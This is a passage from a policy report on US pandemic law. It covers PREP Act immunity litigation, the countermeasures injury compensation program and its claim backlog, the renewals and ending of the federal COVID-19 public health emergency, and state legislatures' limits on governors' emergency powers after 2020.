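New York's law expressly covered an "act or omission". The PREP Act uses the same words to define willful misconduct, but its immunity clause, which covers claims "relating to" the administration and use of countermeasures, doesn't mention omissions. Families could argue that Congress left omissions out of the shield on purpose. Nursing homes could reply that Congress wouldn't have needed an exception for willful omissions unless the shield covered other omissions, and that "relating to" is broad. Both readings are reasonable. The statute doesn't contain HHS's distinction between a conscious decision and a simple failure to act.

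Disputes over whether cases belonged in state or federal court added years to some of them. The Schleider suit reached the Eleventh Circuit in 2021. The judges heard arguments in April 2022 and ruled in October 2024, more than four years after Schleider's death. Their ruling settled only which court should hear the case. In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit sent an Alabama family's suit back to state court, after the defendants had moved it to federal court in 2021. The company that lost *Maglioli* tried the same three arguments against other estates, and the Third Circuit rejected them again in 2024. Zarmi's petition cites a June 2023 news report of a court rejecting similar arguments in 25 appeals.

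The delay was probably worse for the families. Witnesses forget, nursing home staff move on, and elderly spouses may die before trial. Judges could have discouraged some of these removals by making defendants who removed cases frivolously pay the other side's costs. The Eleventh Circuit reminded trial judges of this power in *Schleider*, but by then most appeals courts had settled the issue.

The homes paid for years of appeals, lost almost all of them, and still did not know whether they were immune. A facility planning for the next outbreak cannot safely rely on the shield when deciding how to allocate scarce masks, the kind of decision HHS wanted it to protect. Congress could fix both problems in two sentences by stating whether the shield covers a failure to use a countermeasure and which court decides.

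## Compensation for people injured by countermeasures, 2010–2026

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), the fund that accompanies the PREP Act's immunity, began taking claims in October 2009, the first month of fiscal year 2010. By June 2026 it had paid 60 claims for injuries from COVID-19 products.

### Who can claim and what the fund pays

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within HHS, runs CICP and decides each claim. The injured person can apply, or their survivors or estate can if they have died. The injury must be serious, which generally means it warranted a hospital stay or caused a significant disability.

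Claimants have one year to file from the day they received the product. The deadline applies even if symptoms appear months later or the person has never heard of the program.

They must also show, with "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence, that the product directly caused the injury. Falling ill soon after a vaccination is not enough. The standard is easier to meet for injuries listed in an official HHS table. If a listed injury began within the stated time, HRSA presumes the product caused it unless another cause is more likely. HHS has issued tables for pandemic flu and smallpox products, but in July 2026 it was still planning one for COVID-19.

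The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) covers medical bills, lost income and a death benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) put the death benefit at $448,575 and the limit on lost income at $50,000 a year. CICP does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees.

The program also generally pays only what health insurers and other sources have not covered, so a claimant with good insurance and no lost wages can win a claim and receive nothing. Some awards are tiny. HRSA's list of payments (2025) includes $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after a 2009 swine flu vaccination.

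CICP pays nothing for minor injuries, emotional harm or business losses, although the liability shield also blocks lawsuits over them. If a court decides that a nursing home is immune from suit over a resident's death from COVID-19, the family will usually get nothing from CICP either, because the virus, not a countermeasure, caused the death.

A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask HRSA to reconsider but cannot send new documents. A panel from outside the program reviews the file, and a senior HRSA official makes the final decision, which no court can review. By July 2024 panels had reviewed 392 requests and reversed three decisions, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*. Most requests concerned missed deadlines or missing paperwork, where a panel has little room to disagree, so the small number of reversals does not prove that the reviews are a formality.

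### COVID-19 claims by June 2026

These figures come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), as of June 1, 2026.

| COVID-19 claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 | |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,745 | 47.7% of claims filed |
| Decided | 7,407 | 52.3% of claims filed |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 2,944 | 39.7% of decisions |
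| Denied: missed deadline | 2,633 | 35.5% of decisions |
| Denied: proof not sufficient or injury not covered | 1,457 | 19.7% of decisions |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 | 3.6% of decisions |
| Found eligible | 109 | 1.5% of decisions |

Of the 109 eligible claims, HRSA had paid 60 and was still working out the amount for 45. The other four claimants had no expenses that the program covers. About 78 percent of all COVID-19 claims were about vaccines.

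Most payments have been small. By June 2024, 14 claimants had received a total of about $419,000, of which $370,376 went to one person. The law firm mctlaw, which represents people with vaccine injuries, analyzed later payments in *February 2025 Data Release Shows the CICP is Failing* (2025). It reported one award of $2.56 million for a rare blood clotting disorder, but an average of $4,000 without the two largest awards. Most awards for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, were between $1,000 and $5,500.

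### Why the backlog grew

CICP received 491 claims in its first decade and seven in fiscal year 2020. It received 4,721 in fiscal year 2021 and 6,156 in fiscal year 2022. By February 2023, more than two years after the first vaccinations, HRSA had paid no COVID-19 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023).

HRSA officials gave GAO several reasons:

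- **Staff.** The program had four employees when the pandemic began. HRSA hired 32 more in fiscal year 2022.
- **Paper.** Until September 2021 people had to mail in their claims, and staff spent 20 to 30 minutes typing each one into a computer. HRSA still sent its decisions by certified mail in 2024.
- **Money.** CICP had no direct appropriation until fiscal year 2022.
- **Evidence.** The products were new, so reviewers had little research on what injuries they could cause and had to work through each case individually.

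The need for medical records caused further delay. In an undated statement published by OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks government spending, a CICP spokeswoman said that about 90 percent of claims were waiting for them.

The shortage of evidence was hard to avoid in 2021, but HHS could have prepared better for the other problems. Officials planned to vaccinate most of the country, so even very rare injuries would produce thousands of claims. In March 2020 Congress passed two laws that provided about $30 billion for the pandemic response, and HHS could have moved some of that money into the compensation fund. Sweden's program had contracts for extra medical reviewers before the pandemic, and a Swedish official told GAO that the surge in claims did not lengthen the program's average decision time.

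As of June 2024, American claimants whose files reached medical review had waited 24 months on average for a decision. Those HRSA rejected at the initial check, often for missing the deadline, had waited 14 months.

HRSA has since sped up. It decided about 3,300 COVID-19 claims between April 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace it would decide the rest in about two and a half years. But much of the progress came from denying claims for missing records. Across all products, the total number of these denials rose from 500 in June 2024 to 3,081 in June 2026, and that increase accounts for more than half of the decisions HRSA made in those two years.

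### The older program for routine vaccines

HRSA also helps run the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits drove some vaccine makers out of the business. It covers most routine vaccines, including those for measles and seasonal flu. Claimants petition the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, where a judicial officer called a special master decides the case.

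| | CICP | VICP |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, drugs, tests and devices under a PREP Act declaration | Listed vaccines |
| Deadline | One year after receiving the product | For injuries, three years after the first symptom |
| Proof for injuries not on a table | "Compelling" evidence of direct causation | More likely than not |
| Lost income | Up to $50,000 a year | Actual and expected losses |
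| Pain and suffering | Nothing | Up to $250,000 |
| Death benefit | $448,575 | $250,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | Nothing | Reasonable fees |
| Appeal | One reconsideration within HRSA | Two levels of federal court |
| Funding | Money from Congress | A tax of 75 cents a dose |
| Claims succeeding | 1.5% of COVID-19 decisions by June 2026 | 47% of decisions by February 2025 |

By February 2025, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) had decided 24,602 petitions, compensated 11,659 of them, and paid out more than $5.3 billion. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) pays a larger death benefit and covers more than vaccines. Neither program is quick. VICP's special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days but usually take two to three years, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2024.

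### Whether HRSA is denying valid claims

The 1.5 percent and 47 percent figures are hard to compare because the two programs receive different claims and judge them differently. About 60 percent of VICP's awards come from settlements, in which the government pays without conceding that the vaccine caused the injury. VICP also pays for lawyers, who can collect records and advise people with weak cases not to file.

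More than 260 million Americans received a COVID-19 vaccine. In a group that large, thousands would have had a stroke or heart attack soon after the date of their shot even if they hadn't received it. Some of them would understandably have blamed the vaccine, and HRSA would have been right to deny their claims.

However, only a fifth of the denials were for lack of proof. HRSA rejected the other 80 percent because the claim missed the deadline, lacked the required records or involved a product that was not covered, without deciding what had caused the injury. Some of those people may have had strong cases. Of the 1,566 claims that HRSA either approved or denied because the proof was insufficient or the injury did not qualify, it approved 7 percent.

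The fund appears to reach few of the people who have real reactions. The most common COVID-19 vaccines cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, about five times per million doses. At that rate, giving one dose to each of 260 million people would cause roughly 1,300 cases, about twelve times the total number of claims of all kinds that HRSA has found eligible. Most of those patients probably recovered quickly and had no reason to apply, so this comparison doesn't show that HRSA wrongly denied anyone.

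In a better test, independent doctors would review a random sample of denied claims without knowing HRSA's reasons. They would need to obtain the missing records and include people who applied late. If they often found that the product had caused a serious injury, the program would be failing people it was meant to help. They could also apply VICP's standard of proof to the same files, to separate HRSA's mistakes from the effects of Congress's stricter rule.

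### The constitutional challenge

In October 2023, React19, a group for people who report COVID-19 vaccine injuries, joined several claimants in suing HHS in federal court in Louisiana. They argued that CICP denies people due process and their right to a jury trial.

The due process argument rests on how little CICP offers in exchange for the right to sue. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on liability for nuclear accidents after finding that the law gave victims a reasonable substitute for ordinary lawsuits. CICP is a much poorer substitute, with a one-year deadline, no hearing and no appeal to a judge. But the Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute at all, and judges usually let Congress change liability rules for future injuries. The government can answer the jury claim by arguing that CICP awards are public benefits, which agencies routinely decide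 without juries.

### An injury table for COVID-19

HRSA began work on a COVID-19 injury table in February 2022 and planned to propose it in November 2024. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported that in July 2026 HHS set a new target of November 2026, with a public comment period to follow until January 2027.

A table would speed up decisions on well-established injuries such as myocarditis in young men. It could also help people who applied too late, because anyone who becomes eligible under a table has a year from its publication to file.

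Kennedy, who once called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made", might list injuries that the evidence does not support. Richard Hughes, a health lawyer quoted in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, saw benefits in having a table but warned that Kennedy might make a "scientifically unsound" decision and then argue that no court could review it. The limits on court review have mostly hurt claimants so far, but they might then protect a table under which the government pays for injuries the vaccines did not cause.

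### Moving the vaccines to VICP

COVID-19 vaccines can move to VICP only after the CDC recommends them for routine use in children or pregnant women, HHS adds them to VICP's table, and Congress taxes them. The CDC made that recommendation in 2023. In January 2025 the plaintiffs in *Brundage v. Becerra* sued to make HHS list the vaccines, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a listing has no effect until Congress passes the tax. CICP also remains the only remedy for most claimants while the PREP Act declaration lasts.

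A bill that Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in July 2026 would remove these obstacles. In *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), Doggett's office argued that COVID-19 vaccines now have full approval but their claims are still stuck in the emergency program. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would:

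- let people with COVID-19 vaccine injuries file in VICP, while keeping the PREP Act's immunity
- raise VICP's death benefit and its limit for pain and suffering to $600,000 each
- extend the deadline for injuries from three years to five
- require at least ten special masters, where the law now allows no more than eight
- raise the vaccine tax from 75 cents to $2.20

Even a five-year deadline would be too short for many people vaccinated in early 2021. An existing VICP rule should help them. It gives people who become eligible through a change to the table two years to file for injuries from the previous eight years. However, the extra special masters may not be enough. If most of the vaccine claimants now waiting in CICP switched programs, each of ten special masters would have about twice as many cases as each of the eight had in 2024.

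AVAC (2026), a coalition that promotes adult vaccination, supports the bill. Other lawmakers want to bring back lawsuits instead. The *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* in the House would let people sue over vaccine injuries without going through VICP first, and would remove COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act's covered countermeasures. A similar Senate bill went to committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

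In a lawsuit, claimants would have a judge, a jury and the chance of a much larger award. But they would generally have to prove that the company was at fault or the vaccine was defective, and someone who suffered a rare side effect that the company had properly warned about would probably lose. VICP pays such people without requiring proof of fault. Experts cited by ProPublica also warn that drastic changes to VICP could drive manufacturers out of the market, as lawsuits did in the 1980s.

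Doggett and Smucker's bill would leave CICP's deadline and standard of proof in place for drugs, tests and devices, and for new vaccines until HHS lists them in VICP. Congress could address the most common reasons for denial more directly by starting the one-year deadline when symptoms appear and having HRSA collect medical records itself. Sweden's program collects records with the claimant's permission, and an official there told GAO that this speeds up decisions.

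## Renewing and ending the public health emergency, 2020–2023

A PREP Act declaration can run for years, but the public health emergency that Azar declared under section 319 on January 31, 2020, could last only 90 days at a time. He and his successor, Xavier Becerra, renewed it thirteen times, and it ended on May 11, 2023.

### Thirteen renewals

The signing dates below come from HHS's list of emergency declarations, and the effective dates from the renewal notices.

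| Renewal | Secretary | Signed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Azar | April 21, 2020 | April 26, 2020 |
| 2 | Azar | July 23, 2020 | July 25, 2020 |
| 3 | Azar | October 2, 2020 | October 23, 2020 |
| 4 | Azar | January 7, 2021 | January 21, 2021 |
| 5 | Becerra | April 15, 2021 | April 21, 2021 |
| 6 | Becerra | July 19, 2021 | July 20, 2021 |
| 7 | Becerra | October 15, 2021 | October 18, 2021 |
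| 8 | Becerra | January 14, 2022 | January 16, 2022 |
| 9 | Becerra | April 12, 2022 | April 16, 2022 |
| 10 | Becerra | July 15, 2022 | July 15, 2022 |
| 11 | Becerra | October 13, 2022 | October 13, 2022 |
| 12 | Becerra | January 11, 2023 | January 11, 2023 |
| 13 | Becerra | February 9, 2023 | February 11, 2023 |

In the first twelve notices, the secretaries gave the same reason, the "continued consequences" of the pandemic. HHS's *Renewal of Determination That a Public Health Emergency Exists* (2020), a typical notice, is one sentence long. Neither secretary cited case numbers or listed the powers he still needed. Becerra added a second reason only in the last notice, HHS (2023), writing that he was renewing "to allow for an organized and coordinated transition" out of the emergency.

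Each of the first twelve renewals took effect the day after the previous 90 days ran out, but Azar signed two of them well in advance, the third by three weeks and the fourth by two. He signed the fourth on January 7, 2021. Without it, the emergency would have expired around the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, according to Policy & Medicine's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency Declaration Renewed* (2021).

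Becerra's last renewal began a new 90-day period two months before the old one ended. If he had waited until April to renew the emergency, a full 90-day period would have lasted into July.

### Why the 90-day limit did not force a new decision

Under Section 319, the secretary can renew an emergency without new evidence or a vote. The time limit still has some effect, because an emergency ends unless the secretary renews it. But Congress had tied so many benefits to the COVID-19 emergency that letting it lapse became harder than renewing it.

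Three large relief laws, including the CARES Act, referred to the emergency in provisions on subjects including food aid, telecommunications and veterans' affairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023). Older laws also give the secretary powers during a public health emergency, such as letting doctors prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine if the Drug Enforcement Administration agrees and loosening the conditions on some HIV grants, as ASPR explains.

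By April 2023 it was hard to tell which programs would end with the public health emergency. Some depended only on the section 319 determination, while others also depended on funding, another declaration or an agency's interpretation of its own powers. The Congressional Research Service warned congressional offices that they would have to check programs individually.

Those who used these benefits had good reason to ask for extensions. The American Hospital Association requested one 90-day renewal, and in *HHS renews public health emergency* it praised the declaration for supporting telemedicine and letting hospitals treat patients in other locations.

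HHS also promised to give states 60 days' notice before the emergency ended. Acting secretary Norris Cochran made the promise in HHS's *Public Health Emergency Message to Governors* (2021) on January 22, 2021, two days after Biden took office. He added that the emergency would "likely remain in place for the entirety of 2021". The period then in force ran only until April, so he was telling governors to expect three more renewals before anyone knew how the pandemic would develop. He explained that states needed "predictability and stability", especially in their budgets.

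To keep the promise, HHS had to decide within about 30 days of each renewal whether to renew the emergency again. If it said nothing, states and hospitals could assume it would. After the January 2023 renewal, JD Supra told readers that silence in February would mean an extension beyond April. The promise therefore reversed the default in section 319, since states and hospitals now expected the emergency to continue unless HHS announced otherwise.

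States needed time to prepare, and HHS could have given it to them by ending the emergency powers first and phasing out the benefits later. But HHS could not do this on its own for benefits whose end dates Congress had tied to the emergency.

Officials did not disclose the final decision until late. In January 2023, one official told The Hill that any suggestion of "a specific end date" was untrue (*White House extends COVID-19 public health emergency once again*, 2023). Later that month, the White House announced that the emergency would end on May 11. In a February letter to governors, published by HHS (2023), Becerra gave 90 days' notice instead of 60. He cited current COVID-19 trends and a vaccination program that had reached nearly 270 million Americans.

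### Medicaid enrollment

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid. In March 2020 Congress raised the federal share by 6.2 percentage points, so a state that normally received 50 cents of each dollar it spent could receive 56.2 cents. To get the increase, a state had to keep nearly all enrollees on Medicaid, including people who no longer qualified or had not renewed their coverage.

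The extra money was to last until the end of the quarter in which the public health emergency ended. If the emergency continued one day into a new quarter, states would therefore get three more months of the extra money.

This arrangement kept people insured during a pandemic, when a gap in coverage could stop them from seeking treatment. It also made the emergency harder to end, because Becerra's finding that a disease emergency existed now also determined how long millions of people stayed insured. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* reports that enrollment in Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program rose from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in March 2023. The longer the emergency lasted, the more people would have to prove they still qualified once it ended.

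Congress separated Medicaid's enrollment condition from the public health emergency in the spending law of December 2022. The condition would end on March 31, 2023, whether or not the emergency continued, and states could start removing people from Medicaid the next day. They did so while the emergency was still in force.

GAO found that states had completed 89 million reviews by September 2024. About 27 million people lost coverage in the first 18 months, according to ANCOR's summary of the findings, *GAO Releases Report on Medicaid Disenrollments During Unwinding* (2025). The health policy research group KFF, which stopped counting that September, reported slightly lower totals in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, with over 25 million people removed and over 56 million renewed.

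The Mississippi Free Press reported that 69 percent of these people lost coverage for administrative reasons, such as not returning a form or having an outdated address on file, rather than because they had been found ineligible. Some of them probably had other insurance and ignored the letters, but others still qualified. Those who had become ineligible included young adults who had grown too old for the more generous income limits for children.

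Before the pandemic, 1 million to 1.5 million people left Medicaid every month, including many who still qualified, KFF's Larry Levitt told Fortune (2024). The loss of 27 million people over 18 months averaged 1.5 million a month, the top of that range. But states had put off three years of ordinary removals and then resumed them all at once, which was harder on people who had come to rely on uninterrupted coverage.

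Many people also came back or signed up for the first time. Enrollment in October 2024 was about 79 million, still about 10 percent higher than before the pandemic. By July 2026 the difference had shrunk to 2 percent, according to KFF's *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker*. The 27 million therefore includes people who did not end up uninsured.

Congress could have given the Medicaid money its own end date in 2020 and extended it by vote. Lawmakers would then have had to defend the cost at each extension, but if they had failed to agree during a wave, states could have dropped people from Medicaid. Congress instead tied the money to the public health emergency, which avoided that risk but gave the health secretary a reason to renew the emergency that had nothing to do with whether it was over.

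### How Congress ended the national emergency

The national emergency Trump declared in March 2020 had to be renewed each year, and Biden continued it in February 2021, 2022 and 2023. On January 30, 2023, the White House announced that it would end both the national emergency and the public health emergency on May 11.

Congress passed a joint resolution, H.J.Res. 7, to terminate the national emergency, and Biden signed it on April 10, ending that emergency a month earlier than planned. The House had also passed a bill on January 31 to end the public health emergency immediately, but it did not become law.

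The resolution to end the national emergency and the House bill to end the public health emergency both needed the president's signature, which narrows the legal difference between them. However, the National Emergencies Act sets deadlines for both chambers to vote on a resolution ending an emergency, while section 319 of the Public Health Service Act has no such procedure. Supporters of the House bill therefore had no similar way to force a Senate vote.

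The April resolution is weak evidence that Congress can stop a president who wants to continue an emergency. Biden had already agreed to end this one, and signing the resolution ended it only a month sooner.

Ending the national emergency removed a legal basis for several other measures. The Education Department had used the emergency to suspend student loan payments and interest. But the Medicare and Medicaid waivers could stay in place until May 11, because the Stafford Act declarations also supported them.

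### What continued after May 11

The FDA could keep authorizing unapproved tests, drugs and vaccines because the separate declarations under section 564 generally last until the health secretary ends them, according to the agency's *FAQs*. In March 2023 Becerra amended the finding behind those declarations to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. The last of the declarations will end in June 2027, more than four years after the public health emergency did.

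Patients were still using the products, which was a practical reason to keep the authorizations. But the FDA says that companies must get a reasonable transition period whenever a declaration ends. Becerra could have started that period in 2023 without immediately removing any product from pharmacies.

The PREP Act's liability shield also continued, and now runs through 2029. Congress was able to keep a popular policy without prolonging the emergency. It had extended some of Medicare's telehealth rules through the end of 2024, so patients did not lose video appointments when the emergency ended in May 2023.

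### Emergencies for opioids and mpox

The opioid emergency has lasted longer under section 319 than the COVID-19 emergency did. Acting health secretary Eric Hargan determined on October 26, 2017, that the opioid crisis was a public health emergency, and HHS had renewed that determination 35 times by June 2026. In its March 2026 notice, HHS (2026) gives the same "continued consequences" as its reason.

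The renewals continued after deaths began to fall. NHPR's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025) reported one in March 2025. Overdose deaths fell 26.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to *Overdose Deaths Declining* (Andres and Bretan, 2026). The CDC still predicted 67,798 deaths for the year ending in March 2026, so a secretary could reasonably think the problem was serious enough for an emergency. Section 319 does not distinguish between a sudden crisis and one that has lasted for most of a decade.

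Much less depends on the opioid emergency than depended on the COVID-19 emergency. HHS has used it to collect information and to speed up research and trial projects in addiction treatment, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS*. The secretary can fund research without declaring an emergency, so the declaration mostly saves time. Secretaries more likely renew it because they don't want to announce its end while opioids still kill tens of thousands of people each year.

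Other emergencies have ended on schedule. Becerra declared one for mpox in August 2022, renewed it once that November, and then let it lapse, while still renewing the one for COVID-19. HHS never renewed most of its determinations for hurricanes. The 90-day limit seems to work when few benefits depend on an emergency and ending it carries little political risk.

### Did the pandemic or the benefits keep the emergency going?

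Azar and Becerra had grounds for every renewal because the virus was still spreading. Becerra signed the sixth as the Delta variant was spreading and the eighth about two weeks before the Omicron wave peaked. Even in January 2023, WISH-TV's *Biden administration renews Covid-19 public health emergency* reported that a new subvariant was emerging and that average weekly cases had risen 16.2 percent from the week before. Section 319's trigger is loose enough that Becerra did not have to stretch the law's wording.

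There is also good evidence that dependence on the declaration prolonged it. Cochran promised a year of emergency partly to help states budget, and Becerra signed the last renewal partly to manage the emergency's end. NAEMT's *HHS Renews COVID-19 PHE Declaration* (2022) gave emergency medical workers a similar explanation for the April 2022 renewal, saying that it offered health care providers and state health departments "continued flexibility".

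The White House announced an end date about a month after Congress separated Medicaid from the emergency. That timing fits the dependence explanation but does not prove it, because the House was about to vote on ending the emergency and the worst of the Omicron wave had passed a year earlier.

The pandemic alone probably justified the renewals through January 2022. After that, the benefits that depended on the declaration mattered more. In April 2022, eleven days after the CDC announced that its border expulsions were no longer necessary, Health and Human Services Secretary Xavier Becerra renewed the public health emergency for another 90 days. The two decisions were compatible, since a disease can remain an emergency without justifying expulsions. But Becerra gave the same reason as in every earlier renewal, so readers cannot tell from the notice whether he was responding to the virus or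 protecting the programs tied to the declaration. Congress could require future secretaries to state at each renewal which powers they still need and which current facts justify them.

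## How states changed their emergency powers after 2020

The federal emergency declaration that Azar and Becerra kept renewing mostly released money and waived rules. Governors used their own declarations to close businesses and tell people to stay home. From 2021, many state legislatures passed laws to limit those powers.

### Fifty declarations, mostly under general emergency laws

By the end of March 2020, every governor had declared some kind of emergency, as Hodge, Dunning and Piatt (2023) report in *State Public Health Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*. It was the first time that all 55 state and territorial governors had done so for the same event, according to *New Study Published in Journal of Emergency Management* (2023), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials. *Following the Science* counts 42 governors who issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days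 of one another. By April 1, 47 states had orders closing nonessential businesses, according to Weiss (2021) in *Binding the Bound*.

Some declarations changed little at first. The State Legislative Leaders Foundation's *Who's in Charge Here* notes that some governors initially used them mainly to get federal money.

The Model Act of 2001 had less influence on governors' 2020 declarations than its wide adoption would suggest. By 2006, 38 states had adopted at least some of its provisions, but only 13 governors formally declared a public health emergency in 2020. Four of those 13 also declared a general emergency. Another 33 governors declared only a general emergency, and four declared a disaster. Hodge and colleagues explain that general declarations often gave governors wider powers, such as the power to set aside state purchasing rules or exchange staff and equipment with other states.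 Some governors also thought they needed a general declaration to get money from FEMA.

The two kinds of law sometimes overlap. In Alabama, one section of the state code authorizes both declarations, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Emergency Declaration Authorities Across All States and D.C* (2022).

Whichever kind of emergency they declared, governors and health officials used testing, isolation and quarantine powers modeled on the 2001 act. But the stay-at-home orders relied on broad emergency powers. The act provided lawyers and court hearings only for people in isolation or quarantine, so these protections did little for the millions of healthy people whom governors told to stay home.

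### Who had to agree to a renewal

Some emergency declarations lasted for years, including California's, which ran from March 4, 2020, to February 28, 2023. State law determined how long a governor could keep an emergency in place without the legislature's approval. Michigan and Pennsylvania make a useful comparison because each had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature.

In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency on March 10, 2020. Under the state's Emergency Management Act of 1976, a declaration ends after 28 days unless both chambers approve an extension. Lawmakers extended this one to April 30 but refused to extend it again. Whitmer continued the emergency under a 1945 law that had no time limit, until the state's supreme court struck that law down in October. The Maine Policy Institute, which compared states' emergency laws, later noted that Michigan was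 the only state without a COVID-19 declaration. The state health department continued to require masks in schools under its ordinary powers.

In Pennsylvania, Governor Tom Wolf declared an emergency on March 6, 2020. Under state law, declarations lasted 90 days, and the governor could renew them alone any number of times. The law also let the legislature end an emergency by resolution, and lawmakers voted to do so in June 2020. But the state's supreme court held that the resolution had to go to the governor for his signature or veto, and Wolf vetoed it. He kept renewing the emergency until May 2021, when voters amended the state constitution so that declarations expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Lawmakers ended Wolf's emergency the next month.

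Michigan's rule was much stricter as written, yet the emergency continued for five months after the legislature's consent ended because Governor Whitmer had a second law to use. A legislature that wants a say over renewals also has to prevent governors from using other laws to bypass it.

### What legislatures passed from 2021

State legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health powers between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, and 191 became law, seven of them over a governor's veto. Platt, Moran-McCabe and colleagues (2023) sorted them by type in *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022*. They found that 25 states had passed 65 laws limiting the emergency authority of governors, state health officials or local health officials. Many of the 65 contain more than one kind of limit:

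| Limit | States | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an order can do | 21 | 54 | Idaho barred officials from limiting constitutional rights, including assembly and worship |
| When officials can declare or order | 16 | 20 | Montana's governor needs legislative approval to declare a second emergency on similar facts |
| How long it lasts | 15 | 18 | Wyoming limited stay-at-home orders to 10 days |
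| Who can end it | 11 | 16 | Florida's legislature can end an emergency order by resolution |

The new time limits averaged 33 days, and the longest, Ohio's, was 90 days. Six states also moved powers from one official or body to another. Kansas, for instance, required county commissioners to approve a local health officer's orders on masks, gatherings or businesses.

A larger group of 163 laws dealt with particular measures, such as vaccine requirements, masks and closures. Of these, 95 restricted officials' powers and 68 supported them. Nineteen states passed laws on orders to businesses and 10 passed laws on orders to places of worship, mostly to restrict such orders. More than half of the restrictive laws apply only to COVID-19. Twelve states also barred local governments from using certain measures.

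Local officials lost power in other ways too. The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021) describes a Florida law under which a local emergency order expires after seven days unless the local governing body votes to extend it. No order can last more than 42 days in total, and officials cannot then issue a similar one for the same emergency. As of May 2022, Utah was the only state that had restricted state and local health officials in all four ways listed in the table, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022).

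Twelve states passed 17 laws that expanded emergency authority, and some of those states also limited it. New Jersey, for example, set up a pandemic task force on health disparities but also passed a law ending its governor's public health emergency.

The changes were partisan. Connecticut was the only state with a Democratic legislature to enact more than one restrictive law. Platt and colleagues traced at least 26 bills to a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the free-market group that had opposed the 2001 act.

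Counting laws is a rough way to measure the loss of emergency power. Idaho's four overlapping limits count as four laws. The 25 states do not include Pennsylvania, although its constitutional amendment changed more than most statutes did, or Michigan, although its legislature repealed the 1945 law in July 2021 by adopting a citizens' petition.

States then passed such laws more slowly. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (2024) counts 42 more laws on emergency health powers between late May 2022 and early October 2023, compared with 191 in an earlier period of about the same length. Some of the later laws still made large changes. *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*, a presentation by the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes a 2023 West Virginia law under which an emergency expires after 60 days unless the legislature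 extends it.

In 2025 the Kansas legislature overrode the governor's veto to take away local health officers' authority to limit public gatherings. Utah's legislature passed a bill barring health departments from using "orders of constraint", which include banning gatherings and imposing isolation or quarantine in a declared emergency. As ASTHO describes it, that bill goes well beyond a time limit, because quarantine is among the oldest public health powers and officials would need it for diseases much deadlier than COVID-19.

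### A second model act

In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft laws for states to adopt, approved a Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act. One of its drafters, Robert Gatter of Saint Louis University, explained an early-2023 draft in a presentation, *Resecuring Public Health Powers*. It differs from the 2001 act in several ways:

| | 2001 act | Early-2023 draft |
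|---|---|---|
| Length of a declaration | 30 days | 90 days |
| Renewal | By the governor, without limit | By the governor, without limit, if the legislature has a chance to meet in the first five days |
| Finding | A high probability of mass harm | A rational judgment from the evidence available at the time |
| Ending by the legislature | By majority vote, after a finding that the danger has passed | No special procedure |
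| Court review of the declaration | No clause | Available to anyone with standing to sue |

The draft lets governors issue orders for 20 specific purposes and gives them a general power to reduce the emergency's risks and effects. Gatter says the committee wanted both because judges had begun to read broad grants of power narrowly, while a list alone might leave out something a governor needs. The draft also exempts emergency orders from the slow procedures for making regulations, which had been the basis of successful lawsuits against health officials.

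In return, the governor must consider six factors before issuing an order and publish a record supporting it. A judge can overturn an order or declaration if the governor misread the law, broke a procedural rule, acted arbitrarily or relied on factual claims that lack substantial evidence. The governor must justify each renewal by the same standards. The one-sentence renewals that federal health secretaries signed from 2020 to 2023 would probably not have met those standards.

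The draft is weaker on the legislature's role. Its five-day rule helps in states where lawmakers meet for only part of the year and cannot call themselves into session. But once in session, they can end the emergency only by passing an ordinary bill, which the governor can veto. Gatter cites the Pennsylvania ruling to defend omitting a power to end the emergency by resolution. That ruling is a good reason not to rely on a vote to end an emergency, but it does not rule out requiring a vote to continue one. If a declaration expires unless lawmakers extend it, a governor who wants the extension has no reason to veto their resolution.

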